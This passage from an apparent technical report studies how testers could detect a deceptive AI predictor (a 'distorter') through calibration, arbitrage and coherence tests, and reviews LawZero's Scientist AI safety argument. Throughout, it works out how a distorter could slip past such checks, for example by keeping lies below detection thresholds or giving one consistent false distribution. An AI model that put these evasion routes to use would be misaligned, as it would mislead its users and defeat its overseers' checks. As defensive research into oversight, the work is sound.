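Even honest predictors need many settled questions to meet these standards. Noarov and Roth prove that, for a fixed list of bets, a predictor can learn to satisfy the ε limit from about log(number of bets)/ε² settled questions, ignoring smaller factors. Multicalibration, measured by adding up the errors at all prices, requires at least about 1/ε³ questions, or a million for an error of 0.01. Earlier methods achieved these rates only by randomising their answers, so two identical dams could get different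 probabilities. Noarov and Roth's predictors always give the same answer to the same question, which makes them easier to audit.

*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) finds a similar limit for forecasters that answer questions in sequence. Over T questions, no method can guarantee a total multicalibration error below T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. For a million questions, this is about 10,000, or an average of 0.01 per question. A tester with a stricter threshold will sometimes fail a forecaster that does not distort, so it has to allow a distorter the same margin.

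### What it costs the predictor to pass

Dwork and colleagues also give a procedure for constructing a predictor that passes:

1. Set the price of every question to 0.5.
2. Look for a bet in the tester's class with an average profit above ε. If there is none, stop.
3. Raise the price of each question the bet buys, and lower the price of each question it sells, by half the bet's average profit. Then return to step 2.

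For example, suppose half the dams are old and leak with probability 0.7, while the rest leak with probability 0.5. At a price of 0.50, buying a share in every old dam gains 0.20 on half the questions, or 0.10 averaged over all of them, so the procedure raises the price for old dams to 0.55. It repeats this in smaller and smaller steps until the remaining profit is at most ε.

Each correction reduces the average squared error of the prices by at least three-quarters of the square of the bet's profit. The squared error starts at 0.25 or less and cannot fall below zero, so there can be at most 1/(3ε²) corrections, or about 3,300 when ε is 0.01.

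Each correction adds two copies of one bet's program to the predictor. Dwork and colleagues measure a program's size by its number of elementary logic gates. If each of the tester's bets has at most s gates, the finished predictor needs a number of gates proportional to s/ε², however complicated the real world is. This holds for both no access and sample access.

The starting price of 0.5 is arbitrary, so a distorter could start from prices that serve its goal. The procedure would then remove only the distortions that some bet within the tester's computing limits can exploit. Suppose 900 dams have a true leak probability of 0.10 and 100 have a true probability of 0.30, and the distorter wants all 1,000 to look safe. It starts by reporting 0.10 for every dam. If the tester can't tell the two kinds apart, the only useful bet is to buy shares in all of them, for an average gain of 0.02 per share.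 The corrections stop once the common price is close to 0.12. The distorter still understates the risk of the 100 dangerous dams by about 0.18, and it now overstates the risk of the other 900 by about 0.02.

The distorter needs at most 4/(3ε²) corrections from any starting point. It doesn't need to wait for questions to settle, because it can calculate each bet's profit from its own honest estimates. Its main difficulty is the search in step 2, which is as hard for the distorter as for the tester.

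The tester can also use the procedure, starting from the distorter's answers and correcting them with its own profitable bets, so it can remove any distortion it can find. It needs settled questions to do this, but not the distorter's cooperation. If it later gets better information about the dams, it can continue from the corrected prices, and each significant correction again brings them closer to the truth.

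More recent work gives similar sizes. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) states a version of the result in which the predictor sorts questions into groups and gives each group a single forecast. For yes-no questions, the number of groups it needs is proportional to 1/ε. The number grows very quickly as questions have more possible answers. With eight, the bound is proportional to 1/ε⁷, which at ε = 0.1 is roughly a million times the bound for two, ignoring constants. *Beyond Bernoulli* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extended the definition of outcome indistinguishability to questions with more than two answers, and *Defensive Generation* (2026) applies it to predictions made in sequence.

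### Follow-up questions

Passing a tester with oracle access can take a much larger predictor. A bet can now depend on the predictor's answers to q further questions, so each correction has to include q copies of the current predictor for each copy of the bet. Each correction therefore multiplies the predictor's size by about 2q + 1. If q is 10 and ε is 0.1, the 33 possible corrections could multiply it by more than 10⁴³. The general bound for code access is larger still, with 1/ε² in an exponent of an exponent.

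These are upper limits, and a better construction might lower them. But Dwork and colleagues prove that some of the growth is unavoidable under a standard assumption about how long it takes to count cliques. A *k-clique* is a set of k points in a network that are all linked to one another, and the time needed to count the k-cliques in a network of n points is assumed to grow as n raised to a power proportional to k.

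The proof relies on a shortcut for checking clique counts. A tester can count the 4-cliques in a network of 100 points by querying the predictor for the number of 3-cliques among each point's neighbours, adding up the 100 answers and dividing by 4, because each 4-clique is counted once for each of its points. It can check 5-clique counts by querying for 4-cliques, and so on. Each step takes about n³ operations for a network of n points, however large the cliques are.

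The predictor only has to be right on most questions, so the tester can't rely on every answer. Instead, the tester replaces each question with several related questions about random networks, from which it can recover the original count even if some of the answers are wrong. Because the predictor gives probabilities rather than counts, each question is whether certain binary digits of the count add up to an odd number. If the predictor passes with ε at 1/(100k), its rounded answers must be right at least 94 percent of the time at every clique size. It must then do nearly as much work as counting the largest cliques from scratch.

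In a second result, Dwork and colleagues assume only that some problems solvable with polynomial memory have no efficient randomised solution. They construct a world in which no polynomial-time predictor can pass a particular set of polynomial-time tests with oracle access. But this result needs a much smaller ε, and generating outcomes in that world may take exponential time.

Like the factoring test, these tests can fail an honest predictor that lacks computing power. But they restrict a distorter that has enough computing power. If the distorter lies about many of the 5-cliques and answers truthfully about the 4-cliques, the tester can use the true answers to find the lies. If it lies about the 4-cliques as well, the tester can compare those answers with the ones about 3-cliques. The tester can answer the questions at the lowest level by itself. The distorter can still lie on a few percent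 of questions at each level. The method also needs a rule by which the answers to easy questions determine the answers to harder ones, and no such rule is available for most questions about dams.

The tester also has to choose its follow-up questions after seeing the question it wants to check. Dwork and colleagues show that a tester that asks all its questions beforehand and keeps only t bits of notes has no more power than one with sample access and a larger class of distinguishers, one for each of the 2ᵗ possible sets of notes. They argue that auditors of risk scores used in court should at least be able to query the program freely, not just see a record of its past predictions.

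### What the user can still lose

Passing these tests also gives the predictor's users some protection. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) discusses a version of the definition whose distinguishers calculate a user's losses. In the simulated world, dams leak exactly as often as reported, so the owner can do no better than act on the reports. If acting on the reports and following some other rule each lead to the same losses in the real world as in the simulated one, then acting on the reports is at least as good as following that rule in the real world too.

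In the earlier example, 30 of 100 dams will leak, a leak costs 1 and a repair costs 0.4. If a rule in the tester's class can identify ten of the bad dams, the owner can pay 4 for repairs and 20 for leaks, or 24 in total. A predictor that passes this version must let the owner do about as well. A total of 24 is still 12 more than the owner would pay if they knew all 30 bad dams. The guarantee covers only average losses over many dams, so it may not protect the owner of any particular one.

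### Questions that differ from the tested ones

All these guarantees apply only to questions drawn from the same distribution as the ones the tester checks. If the tester settles only questions about leaks within a year, it learns nothing about the distorter's answers about leaks over the next ten years. The distorter can report honest one-year probabilities and false ten-year ones, and every bet on the settled questions will still have zero expected profit.

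A tester that can pay to settle some questions early, such as by sending engineers to inspect dams, can partly prevent this. As with secret tests, it should pick the dams at random after collecting the answers. It can also inspect more dams in the groups where it suspects lies, as the example with 57 bets suggests. To do so, it must choose the groups in advance or correct for the number of groups it considered. For questions that no inspection can settle, such as those about repaired dams, the tester can only check whether the predictor's answers are consistent with one another.

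## Arbitrage tests on language models

Even when no questions have been settled, a tester can look for bets against a model's predictions that profit whatever happens. Several researchers have done this with real language models, but none tested a model built to mislead. Their results mostly measure how inconsistent ordinary models' answers are. A tester would have to distinguish a distorter's false answers from this ordinary inconsistency.

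### Ten checks with moving prices

Paleka and colleagues based their consistency checks on ten rules of probability. They collected questions from prediction-market sites and news articles, had a language model combine them into linked sets, and asked the forecaster each question separately. Nearly every forecaster they tested answered 5,000 sets, 500 for each rule.

They scored each set by imagining an automated market whose prices move as a bettor trades. If the bettor moves the price of a statement from p to q, it earns log q − log p if the statement is true and log(1 − q) − log(1 − p) if it is false. The score is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee. For a statement priced at a and its negation priced at b, it works out to

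−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

Prices of 0.5 and 0.6 should add up to 1 but are off by 0.10. They score about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for failing a check. Prices of 0.89 and 0.01 are also off by 0.10, but they score about 0.057. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1, where a small change in price can mean the difference between a rare event and a nearly impossible one.

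A distorter could still pass while understating a danger tenfold. Suppose the honest probability of a disaster is 0.01, and the distorter reports 0.001 for the disaster and 0.99 for its negation. Its score is about 0.005, half the threshold.

Ordinary models often failed these checks in 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the better reasoning models, failed 58 percent of the negation checks on the market questions. It also failed 56 percent of the paraphrase checks, in which the two questions differ only in wording.

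Forecasters that broke the rules more also tended to be less accurate. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. For the rule that P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B), the correlation between violations and Brier score was 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the negation rule, it was 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on the news questions. They tested few forecasters, and they note that part of the correlation may arise because better models do better at both tasks.

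The correlation between consistency and accuracy gives little reassurance about a distorter. Ordinary models may be both inconsistent and inaccurate because their ability is limited, but a distorter is inaccurate because of its goal, so a very capable one could be consistent and still wrong.

### The largest guaranteed profit

The ten rules cover only part of what coherence requires. Andrews and Sarkar instead search over every possible combination of bets on a given set of answers. This requires knowing every logical link between the questions, so they ask about stock returns. They divide a stock's daily return by the standard deviation of its last 60 daily returns, and sort the result into four bins with edges at −1, 0 and 1. Each question is about whether the next day's result will fall in a particular bin or combination of bins. Leaving out the impossible and certain events, there are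 14 such questions.

Let pᵢ be the price of event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor buys bᵢ shares of event i, or sells if bᵢ is negative. The arbitrage profit is

max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The sum is the bettor's profit in outcome j. The inner minimum is the profit in the bettor's worst outcome, and the outer maximum is the largest such profit over all allowed bets. The limit on total shares keeps the profit finite. Finding this maximum is a *linear program*, a problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints, and standard software solves it quickly if the list of outcomes isn't too long.

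In one of their examples, a model gave these three answers among its 14:

| Event | Reported probability | Bettor's order | Nearest coherent forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return from −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | buy 1/3 share | 0.4111 |
| Return from 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | buy 1/3 share | 0.3944 |
| Return from −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | sell 1/3 share | 0.8056 |

The first two events make up the third, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833. The bettor pays 0.2611 for its two purchases and receives 0.2722 for its sale. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the bettor collects 1/3 on one of the purchases and owes 1/3 on the sale. Otherwise, none of the bets pays out. The bettor keeps the difference of 0.0111 in both cases.

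The last column shows a second way to read the same number. Every linear program has a *dual*, a companion problem with the same optimal value. Here the dual problem is to find the coherent forecast closest to the reported one, measuring distance by the largest change to any single answer. In the example, each of the three answers must change by 0.0111.

Half of this equivalence is easy. If some coherent forecast is within 0.0111 of every price, then a bettor who trades a total of one share has an expected gain of at most 0.0111 under that forecast. A guaranteed profit can't be larger than the expected profit, so the arbitrage profit is also at most 0.0111. The proof of the other half uses the minimax theorem, as does Sandroni's proof.

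The dual gives the tester a lower bound on the predictor's largest error before any question settles. Because the true probabilities are coherent, an arbitrage profit of 0.05 per share proves that at least one answer is wrong by 0.05 or more. The dual also implies that if a distorter's honest estimates are coherent and it never moves an answer by more than 0.01, no bettor can guarantee a profit of more than 0.01 per share.

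### The background level of incoherence

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 stock-days, each a particular stock on a particular date between August and December 2025. They showed each model the stock's last 60 daily returns and, in the main experiment, asked each question in a new session with no access to the other questions or answers. They collected 365,100 answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that they studied in most detail, gave 345,500 of them.

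GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models, with a mean arbitrage profit of 0.002067. Its answers allowed a profit of at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding cannot explain these profits, because the models reported four decimal places and rounding at that precision can produce a profit of at most 0.00005. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with a mean profit of 0.1994, so the largest error among its 14 answers averaged about 0.20 or more.

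The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.1966 to 0.2157, but the two rankings mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, which could affect their accuracy scores. GPT-OSS-120B could not have seen them, because OpenAI released it before the period began.

Andrews and Sarkar also asked about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead. The mean profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, roughly four times the mean profit for the next day's return. A tester can therefore run this test immediately on questions that will not resolve for ten years, though the background profit may be higher.

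*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested more recent models on the rule about conditions from the dam example. The models had to infer the condition from a short set of records, such as an inspection log. Potash asked for each probability in a separate call and compared the direct answer with the one implied by the answers about conditions. The gap, measured in *log-odds*, log(p/(1 − p)), averaged 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, the two most coherent of the seven models. The models passed simple checks, such as whether probabilities add up to 1, in almost every case, so the failures came from reasoning through the condition.

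More reasoning did not reliably make models more coherent. The most coherent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens (units of text) per answer, while three less coherent ones used 4,400 to 7,200.

### Joint questions, stray remarks and separate sessions

Adding questions can never lower the arbitrage profit, and Andrews and Sarkar found that joint questions raised it. For pairs of stocks, adding 16 questions about both returns at once raised the mean profit by 0.0024. Joint questions about several days also raised it.

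A follow-up experiment kept the number of questions fixed and varied only whether they were linked. A linked set included an event and all its parts, such as "stock A falls in the lowest bin" and the combinations of that event with each of stock B's four bins. A dispersed set had the same number of joint questions but never included all the parts of any event. Profits were higher for linked sets, by 0.00097 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days. A tester with a limited number of questions should therefore use them to cover all the parts of an event.

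Irrelevant remarks had a much larger effect. Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the supposed user, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." Some notes increased GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence tenfold. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism about the stock and one in which the user admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70 percent.

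One possible explanation is that a number in the prompt pulls every answer towards it. Suppose a model would answer 0.30 for an event and 0.70 for its complement, and the note moves each answer a tenth of the way to 0.70. The answers become 0.34 and 0.70, which add up to 1.04 and allow a profit of 0.02 per share.

Training may also make answers depend on context. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, considers a model trained to imitate two writers, one who asserts a statement and one who denies it. If a question's style suggests the first writer with probability 0.6, a perfect imitator gives the statement probability 0.6. When the style favors the second writer, it gives 0.4. A bettor can buy a bet on the statement at 0.4 and sell it at 0.6, gaining 0.20 whether or not the statement is true. More data doesn't remove the gap, because the imitator already predicts the writers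 correctly.

This makes one kind of distortion harder to identify. If a predictor tells an anxious owner that a dam is dangerous and a relaxed owner that it is safe, it may be steering both owners or copying the different things people write in those moods. A tester looking for other distortions can reduce this noise by wording every question in the same neutral way.

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one query, GPT-OSS-120B's arbitrage profit fell almost to the level of rounding error. The profit also fell when they paired each event with its complement, but it rose when they paired events with weaker logical links.

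This suggests that separate sessions are a harder test for a distorter too. In a single query, the distorter has access to all the answers the tester will compare, so it can adjust them to fit each other. In separate sessions, it must arrive at the same false distribution every time without access to its other answers. The difficult part seems to be making answers to different questions fit together, since repeating an answer is easy. Across five passes, 95 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical.

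The evidence for this inference comes from one honest model and a small set of questions. A distorter could give consistent answers in separate sessions by using a fixed rule to produce its false distribution, or by looking up its earlier answers in a memory shared between sessions.

### How large a lie would stand out

If the distorter reports 0.10 for the dam but leaves the honest 0.70 for no leak, the bettor gains 0.20 on two shares, or 0.10 per share. This is nearly 50 times GPT-OSS-120B's average, so the lie would be obvious in that model. It would be unremarkable in Mistral Small 3.2, whose average is twice as large as this gain.

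A distorter can keep its answer about the negation consistent by subtracting from 1, so suppose it reports 0.10 for a leak and 0.90 for no leak. The tester then asks about 19 mutually exclusive causes that cover every possible leak. The distorter answers honestly, giving each cause a probability of about 0.016, for a total of 0.30. The bettor buys the leak at 0.10 and sells all 19 causes for 0.30. It gains 0.20 on 20 shares, or only 0.01 per share. GPT-OSS-120B reached that level on six of 100 stock-days, with no known incentive to deceive.

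In general, if a lie of size d shows up only in a relation like this one among n answers, the measured profit is about d/n. The tester can partly compensate by looking at the total discrepancy, but small honest errors in many answers can also add up to a large total.

Potash's test gives a similar comparison for newer models. Moving an answer from 0.30 to 0.10 changes its log-odds by 1.35. If the distorter answers the questions about conditions honestly, the whole change shows up as a gap about 17 times the average gap for GPT-6.1 Sol. Moving the answer from 0.30 to 0.28 changes the log-odds by only 0.10, which is between the average gaps of the two most coherent models, so the tester would have no reason to suspect distortion.

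As ordinary models become more coherent, cruder distortions become easier to notice. But comparison with ordinary models, however coherent they are, won't expose a distorter whose answers all come from one false distribution.

### The cost of a complete check

The linear program has to consider every possible outcome, and these multiply quickly. With four bins a day, h days have 4ʰ possible outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar stopped at four days:

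| Days | Possible outcomes | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 14 |
| 2 | 16 | 52 |
| 3 | 64 | 122 |
| 4 | 256 | 248 |

Ten days would have more than a million possible outcomes, and a month of 21 trading days would have more than four trillion. Asking a few hundred questions about that month would take little computation, but writing out the full linear program would take a lot.

Some methods avoid listing every outcome. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* describes *column generation*, which starts with a few outcomes and looks for a probability distribution over them that matches the prices. If there is none, it uses a logic solver to find another outcome that would improve the fit, and repeats until the prices match or no such outcome exists. This can work well in practice, but the logic solver may take exponential time.

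Some such difficulty seems unavoidable, because checking coherence is NP-complete. It is as hard as ordinary satisfiability, and a "yes" answer can be checked quickly with a suitable certificate. Checking coherence stays NP-complete even for some kinds of statements whose ordinary satisfiability is easy to decide. *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (2025) reviews richer languages for stating probabilities, some of which lead to problems that are probably harder still.

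If k prices are coherent, some distribution over at most k + 1 outcomes produces all of them, and that distribution can serve as the certificate. For 248 answers, the predictor could supply a list of at most 249 outcomes with their probabilities, and the tester could confirm every answer by addition, even if there were trillions of possible outcomes. A tester could demand such a list and leave the search to the predictor. An honest predictor would have to do the same search, though, and the list would prove only that the answers are coherent.

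Proving incoherence can be harder. A Dutch book is a short list of bets, but to confirm that it always profits, the tester may have to show that no outcome produces a loss. No known method does this quickly in general.

A tester can also bet on only a few statements at a time. Dragonevskiy studies bettors that may use at most k linked statements per bet. For a fixed k, the work grows only polynomially with the number of statements, but the exponent rises steeply with k. A set of 1,000 statements contains about 500,000 pairs, 166 million groups of three, and 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten.

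Checking probabilities in small groups can miss contradictions. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* gives the example of a disease that requires at least two of three genes, while each gene appears in 60 percent of patients. Any two of these figures are compatible, because every patient could have at least one of the two genes. All three together are incompatible, because a bettor could buy one share in each gene, which pays 1 if a random patient has it, for a total of 1.80 and always collect at least 2.

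### Random spot checks

If a tester can't check every relation, it can check a random sample. Suppose a distorter's answers break 100 relations out of a million. Each random check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one, so the chance that n checks miss them all is

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/10,000).

With 10,000 checks, the tester has a 0.37 probability of missing all the violated relations. It needs about 46,000 checks to reduce this probability to 0.01. Those checks cover less than 5 percent of the relations, and a program could run them.

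This calculation assumes that an honest predictor would break no relations. Suppose instead that it has a 1 percent chance of breaking each relation, independently of the others. It will then break about 10,000 out of a million, give or take 100. A distorter that adds 100 more would not stand out even if the tester checked all one million.

The tester then has to use the size or location of the failures. It can look only for large violations, or it can concentrate on questions where a lie would be useful, such as those about one important dam. The second approach resembles a forecasting method in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), which generates a cluster of questions related to the one the user wants answered. A tester that takes this approach doesn't check questions outside the cluster.

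Keeping some kinds of check secret may help here too, because a distorter that prepares only for the published checks may still contradict itself on others. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's answers to satisfy one or two of their rules, the answers did not reliably become more consistent on the other rules.

### Correcting answers and training against the bettor

A tester that finds incoherent answers can replace them with nearby coherent ones. If the predictor gives a probability of 0.10 that the dam leaks and 0.70 that it doesn't, the closest coherent pair is 0.20 and 0.80, which halves the distortion in the answer about the leak. The total squared error of the two answers falls from 1.30 to 1.28 if the dam leaks and from 0.10 to 0.08 if it doesn't. Dragonevskiy restates the general theorem that moving a set of incoherent answers to the nearest coherent set, measured by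 squared distance, lowers their total squared error in every possible outcome.

The theorem covers only the total error, so individual answers can get worse. If the dam doesn't leak, the error on the first answer rises from 0.01 to 0.04. This may partly explain why Paleka and colleagues saw no reliable gain in accuracy when they corrected answers using a few rules. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, however, reports significant gains in both consistency and accuracy from a method that reconciles the answers in each cluster using the model's written reasoning as well as its probabilities.

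*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes that developers also use the bettor's arbitrage profit as a penalty in training, since computing it requires no outcomes or human labels and it equals zero exactly when the answers are coherent. The training set could include several wordings of each question, and a second model could propose questions on which the first is likely to contradict itself.

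Andrews stresses that coherence is not enough for good behaviour, and the dam example shows why the penalty would not push a distorter towards honesty. The prices 0.10 and 0.70 become coherent, and the penalty falls to zero, if either the first rises to 0.30 or the second rises to 0.90. If something else in training rewards the false 0.10, the combined incentive is to raise the honest 0.70 to 0.90.

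Training for accuracy alone has mixed effects on coherence. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to forecast events and then ran six of Paleka and colleagues' checks on it. The average arbitrage score fell from 0.016 to 0.004 on "and" questions but rose from 0.043 to 0.063 on negations.

Dragonevskiy trained small models against a bettor, in experiments that other researchers have yet to replicate. The profit available from negations fell by a factor of about 100, and the improvement carried over to a more complex pattern not used in training. But in half the runs, the model ended up giving uninformative answers, which are easy to make coherent. Adding a term that rewarded calibration prevented this. In a larger model with 7 billion parameters, the measured incoherence fell nearly to zero, but the model was also almost completely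 certain of its answers to most questions, a problem that the arbitrage profit alone would not have revealed.

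## The Scientist AI Predictor and the cost of coordinated errors

Penalising incoherence cannot make a predictor honest if something else in its training rewards a false answer. Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, propose to remove that reward. They argue that a predictor trained this way is very unlikely to become dangerous by accident, because serious harm would require many false answers that are all consistent with one another.

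### A predictor with no stake in its answers

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world instead of acting in it. Its training objective has a single best solution, so they expect more computing power to bring the system closer to that solution and make it safer. Bengio and colleagues gave the formal argument a year later, in the paper that supplied this report's standard of honesty.

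The central component, the *Predictor*, takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the posterior probability P(y | x). The posterior comes from a fixed set of training records and a broad prior, such as one that favours simpler causal models.

Ordinary text is full of false claims and of people pursuing goals, so LawZero would rewrite it before training. It would present direct measurements, proven theorems and program outputs as facts, and almost everything else as acts of communication, such as "the owner wrote in March that the dam was sound". The Predictor would then estimate whether the dam was sound. A second component, the *Explainer*, proposes unobserved statements that might account for a record. When someone has claimed that the dam is sound, the Explainer must include "the dam is sound" among these statements, so that users can ask about the dam itself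 rather than what people would say about it.

Training must also be *consequence-invariant*, which means no part of it may reward or select a Predictor because of the effects of its answers. Developers may not even choose between two versions by comparing how their forecasts turned out after release, since a version could score well by making its own forecasts come true. The Predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its answers. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes training questions of the form "what would be the probability of Y if you answered q?", asked for many values of q. The paper says that making sure the Predictor answers these accurately is still an open problem.

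Bengio and colleagues illustrate the formal definition with a number z that moves one step right or left at a time. The chance of a step right equals the Predictor's published forecast if that forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, so any forecast in this range is self-fulfilling. To steer z towards 5, a Predictor would forecast 0.75 for a step right whenever z is below 5, including at 3 and −3. But the left and right sides of this world are mirror images, so a consequence-invariant Predictor that forecasts 0.75 for a step right at 3 must forecast 0.75 for a step left at −3. It therefore cannot steer z towards 5 from both positions. It could still steer z towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse.

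They also don't require the Predictor to have this property throughout training, because an untrained network will almost certainly lack it. They require only that the training process treat mirror-image Predictors alike. This removes the incentive to distort, but a Predictor could still give distorted answers by chance or as a side effect of something else it learned.

### What counts as dangerous

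Before the system releases an answer, a *guardrail* gets two more probabilities from the Predictor: the chance of a harmful event H, chosen by the designers, if the system releases the answer, and the chance of H if it doesn't. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by at least a set amount. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55 percent but also estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds the figure.

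A Predictor is *dangerous* if using it behind this guardrail over a whole deployment raises the log-odds of H by more than a second threshold, compared with never answering anything. The rise is measured under the honest posterior. If the training data give no hint of some hazard, an honest Predictor will miss it too, so the definition does not count this as danger. The definition depends only on effects, so it covers Predictors that cause harm through a shared mistake as well as distorters with a goal.

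Small risks can add up. Suppose the guardrail withholds any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01 or more, and the system releases 1,000 answers that each raise them by 0.005. If the increases add, the odds of harm grow about 150-fold. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume separately that the honest posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail.

### Loss bands and the safety theorem

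The *loss* J(Q) measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the posterior, and it is zero only if they match it exactly. Bengio and colleagues divide the possible losses into intervals of equal width. The Predictors whose loss falls in a given interval form a *loss band*. Bengio and colleagues start training from a randomly initialised network and, within each band, compare the trained Predictors with the random ones.

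They define two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger that fraction can become within any band, at any step of training.

Theorem 5.26 states that, at every step of training,

probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The table shows how this works with invented numbers for a single training step.

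| Loss band | Dangerous before training, per million | Dangerous now, per million | Share of trained Predictors in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 2 | 10% |
| Middle | 3 | 15 | 30% |
| Low | 2 | 8 | 60% |

R_shell is 3 per million. The fraction grows by factors of 2, 5 and 4 in the three bands, so C_bad is 5 and the theorem's bound is 15 per million. The actual probability is the average of the third column weighted by the fourth, or 9.5 per million.

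The proof generalises this example. The overall probability is the average of the bands' dangerous fractions, weighted by the share of Predictors in each band. Before training, each band's dangerous fraction is at most R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. The overall probability is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell.

Training can move Predictors from one band to another without affecting the bound. It affects the bound only if it favours dangerous Predictors over others with similar losses.

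The theorem is correct but establishes little by itself, and the safety case depends on the two quantities being small. The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite. If dangerous Predictors made up 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of a band before training and half of it afterwards, C_bad would be at least 0.5 × 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. That is finite, but the theorem's upper bound on the probability of danger would then be one half or more. However small R_shell is, the theorem is not reassuring without a separate reason to think that training does not select for dangerous Predictors.

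For readers who doubt that C_bad is small, an appendix gives a simpler result. If the Predictor converges to the posterior and the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the system is safe in the limit. This result covers only the end of an ideal training run, whereas the theorem is meant to cover every step before that.

### Why dangerous Predictors might be rare

*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) contains an early version of the argument that R_shell is small. If about one move in a hundred is good enough in Go and a win takes about 100 good moves, a player who moves at random wins with probability of about 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Bengio argued that predictors able to steer the world against human resistance are similarly rare among all possible predictors.

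The 2026 paper applies this to a mental-health chatbot whose replies the Predictor checks for safety. H is severe harm to many users who were healthy to begin with. Bengio and colleagues suppose that this would take 100 false judgments of safety for each of 100 users, or 10,000 in total. If 1 percent of the Predictors in a loss band made any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be

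0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The 1 percent figure is only illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. R_shell is the actual fraction of Predictors that make the whole set of errors.

An appendix replaces the independence assumption with a geometric argument. It represents a Predictor's errors as a vector with one coordinate for each answer that can vary. In the simplest case, the loss fixes the vector's length, and the vector is equally likely to point in any direction. If only 100 of 10,000 coordinates matter for the harm, they carry 1 percent of the squared error on average. If the harm requires them to carry at least 10 percent, the appendix's formula puts the fraction of dangerous Predictors below 10⁻³¹³.

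The general version of the bound on the dangerous fraction of a band after training is

exp(K + K_μ + log N − dΨ).

Here dΨ, about 722 in the example, measures how rare dangerous error patterns are. The other three terms work against it. N is the number of different error patterns that would cause the harm, K_μ measures how much the random starting networks favour such patterns, and K measures how well the information that training uses, such as gradients, happens to single out dangerous Predictors. Bengio and colleagues expect, but haven't proved, that K and log N grow with the number of coordinates that matter for the harm rather than with the much larger total.

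This argument concerns harms that require many errors or very large ones. Other harms could result from one moderate error, such as a single false answer about a dam, and a sizeable fraction of the Predictors in a band might make that error. The theorem would still hold, but its bound would be useless. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that its formal case rests on assumptions and does not cover one-off honest mistakes or misuse.

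### The training objective as the tester

In this design, the training process does the tester's job. It samples questions, scores the Predictor's answers and adjusts the Predictor to reduce the loss. The loss is an average over the sampled questions:

J(Q) = average of J₍ₓ,ᵧ₎(Q) over questions (x, y) drawn from a distribution π.

Bengio and colleagues require π to give the guardrail's questions about harm a total weight of at least τ. Without this minimum, training might hardly ever check the answers that matter most for safety.

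The minimum applies to the whole family of safety questions, so any single question may get very little weight. Suppose τ is 0.01 and a Predictor reports 0.10 instead of 0.30 on one in every 10,000 safety questions. With the usual logarithmic score, each false answer adds about 0.15 to the loss on that question. Averaged over all questions, the increase is about 0.00000015. An honest Predictor's approximation errors could easily be larger, so the total loss would not reveal the distortion. Outcome indistinguishability had the same difficulty detecting lies about small groups.

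A greater problem is that no one can compute the loss as the theorem defines it, because no one can compute the posterior. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior an "idealized intractable target" and say that a Predictor approaches it only up to an error that depends on the computing budget, whose size they leave to future work. In practice, training would have to score what it can compute, such as how well the answers fit the records and one another. The tester's budget is then the computing time available for training, which limits how many questions the tester can sample and how thoroughly it can check each one. This reading is an inference, but it suggests that training does not penalize a distortion that no check within that budget detects.

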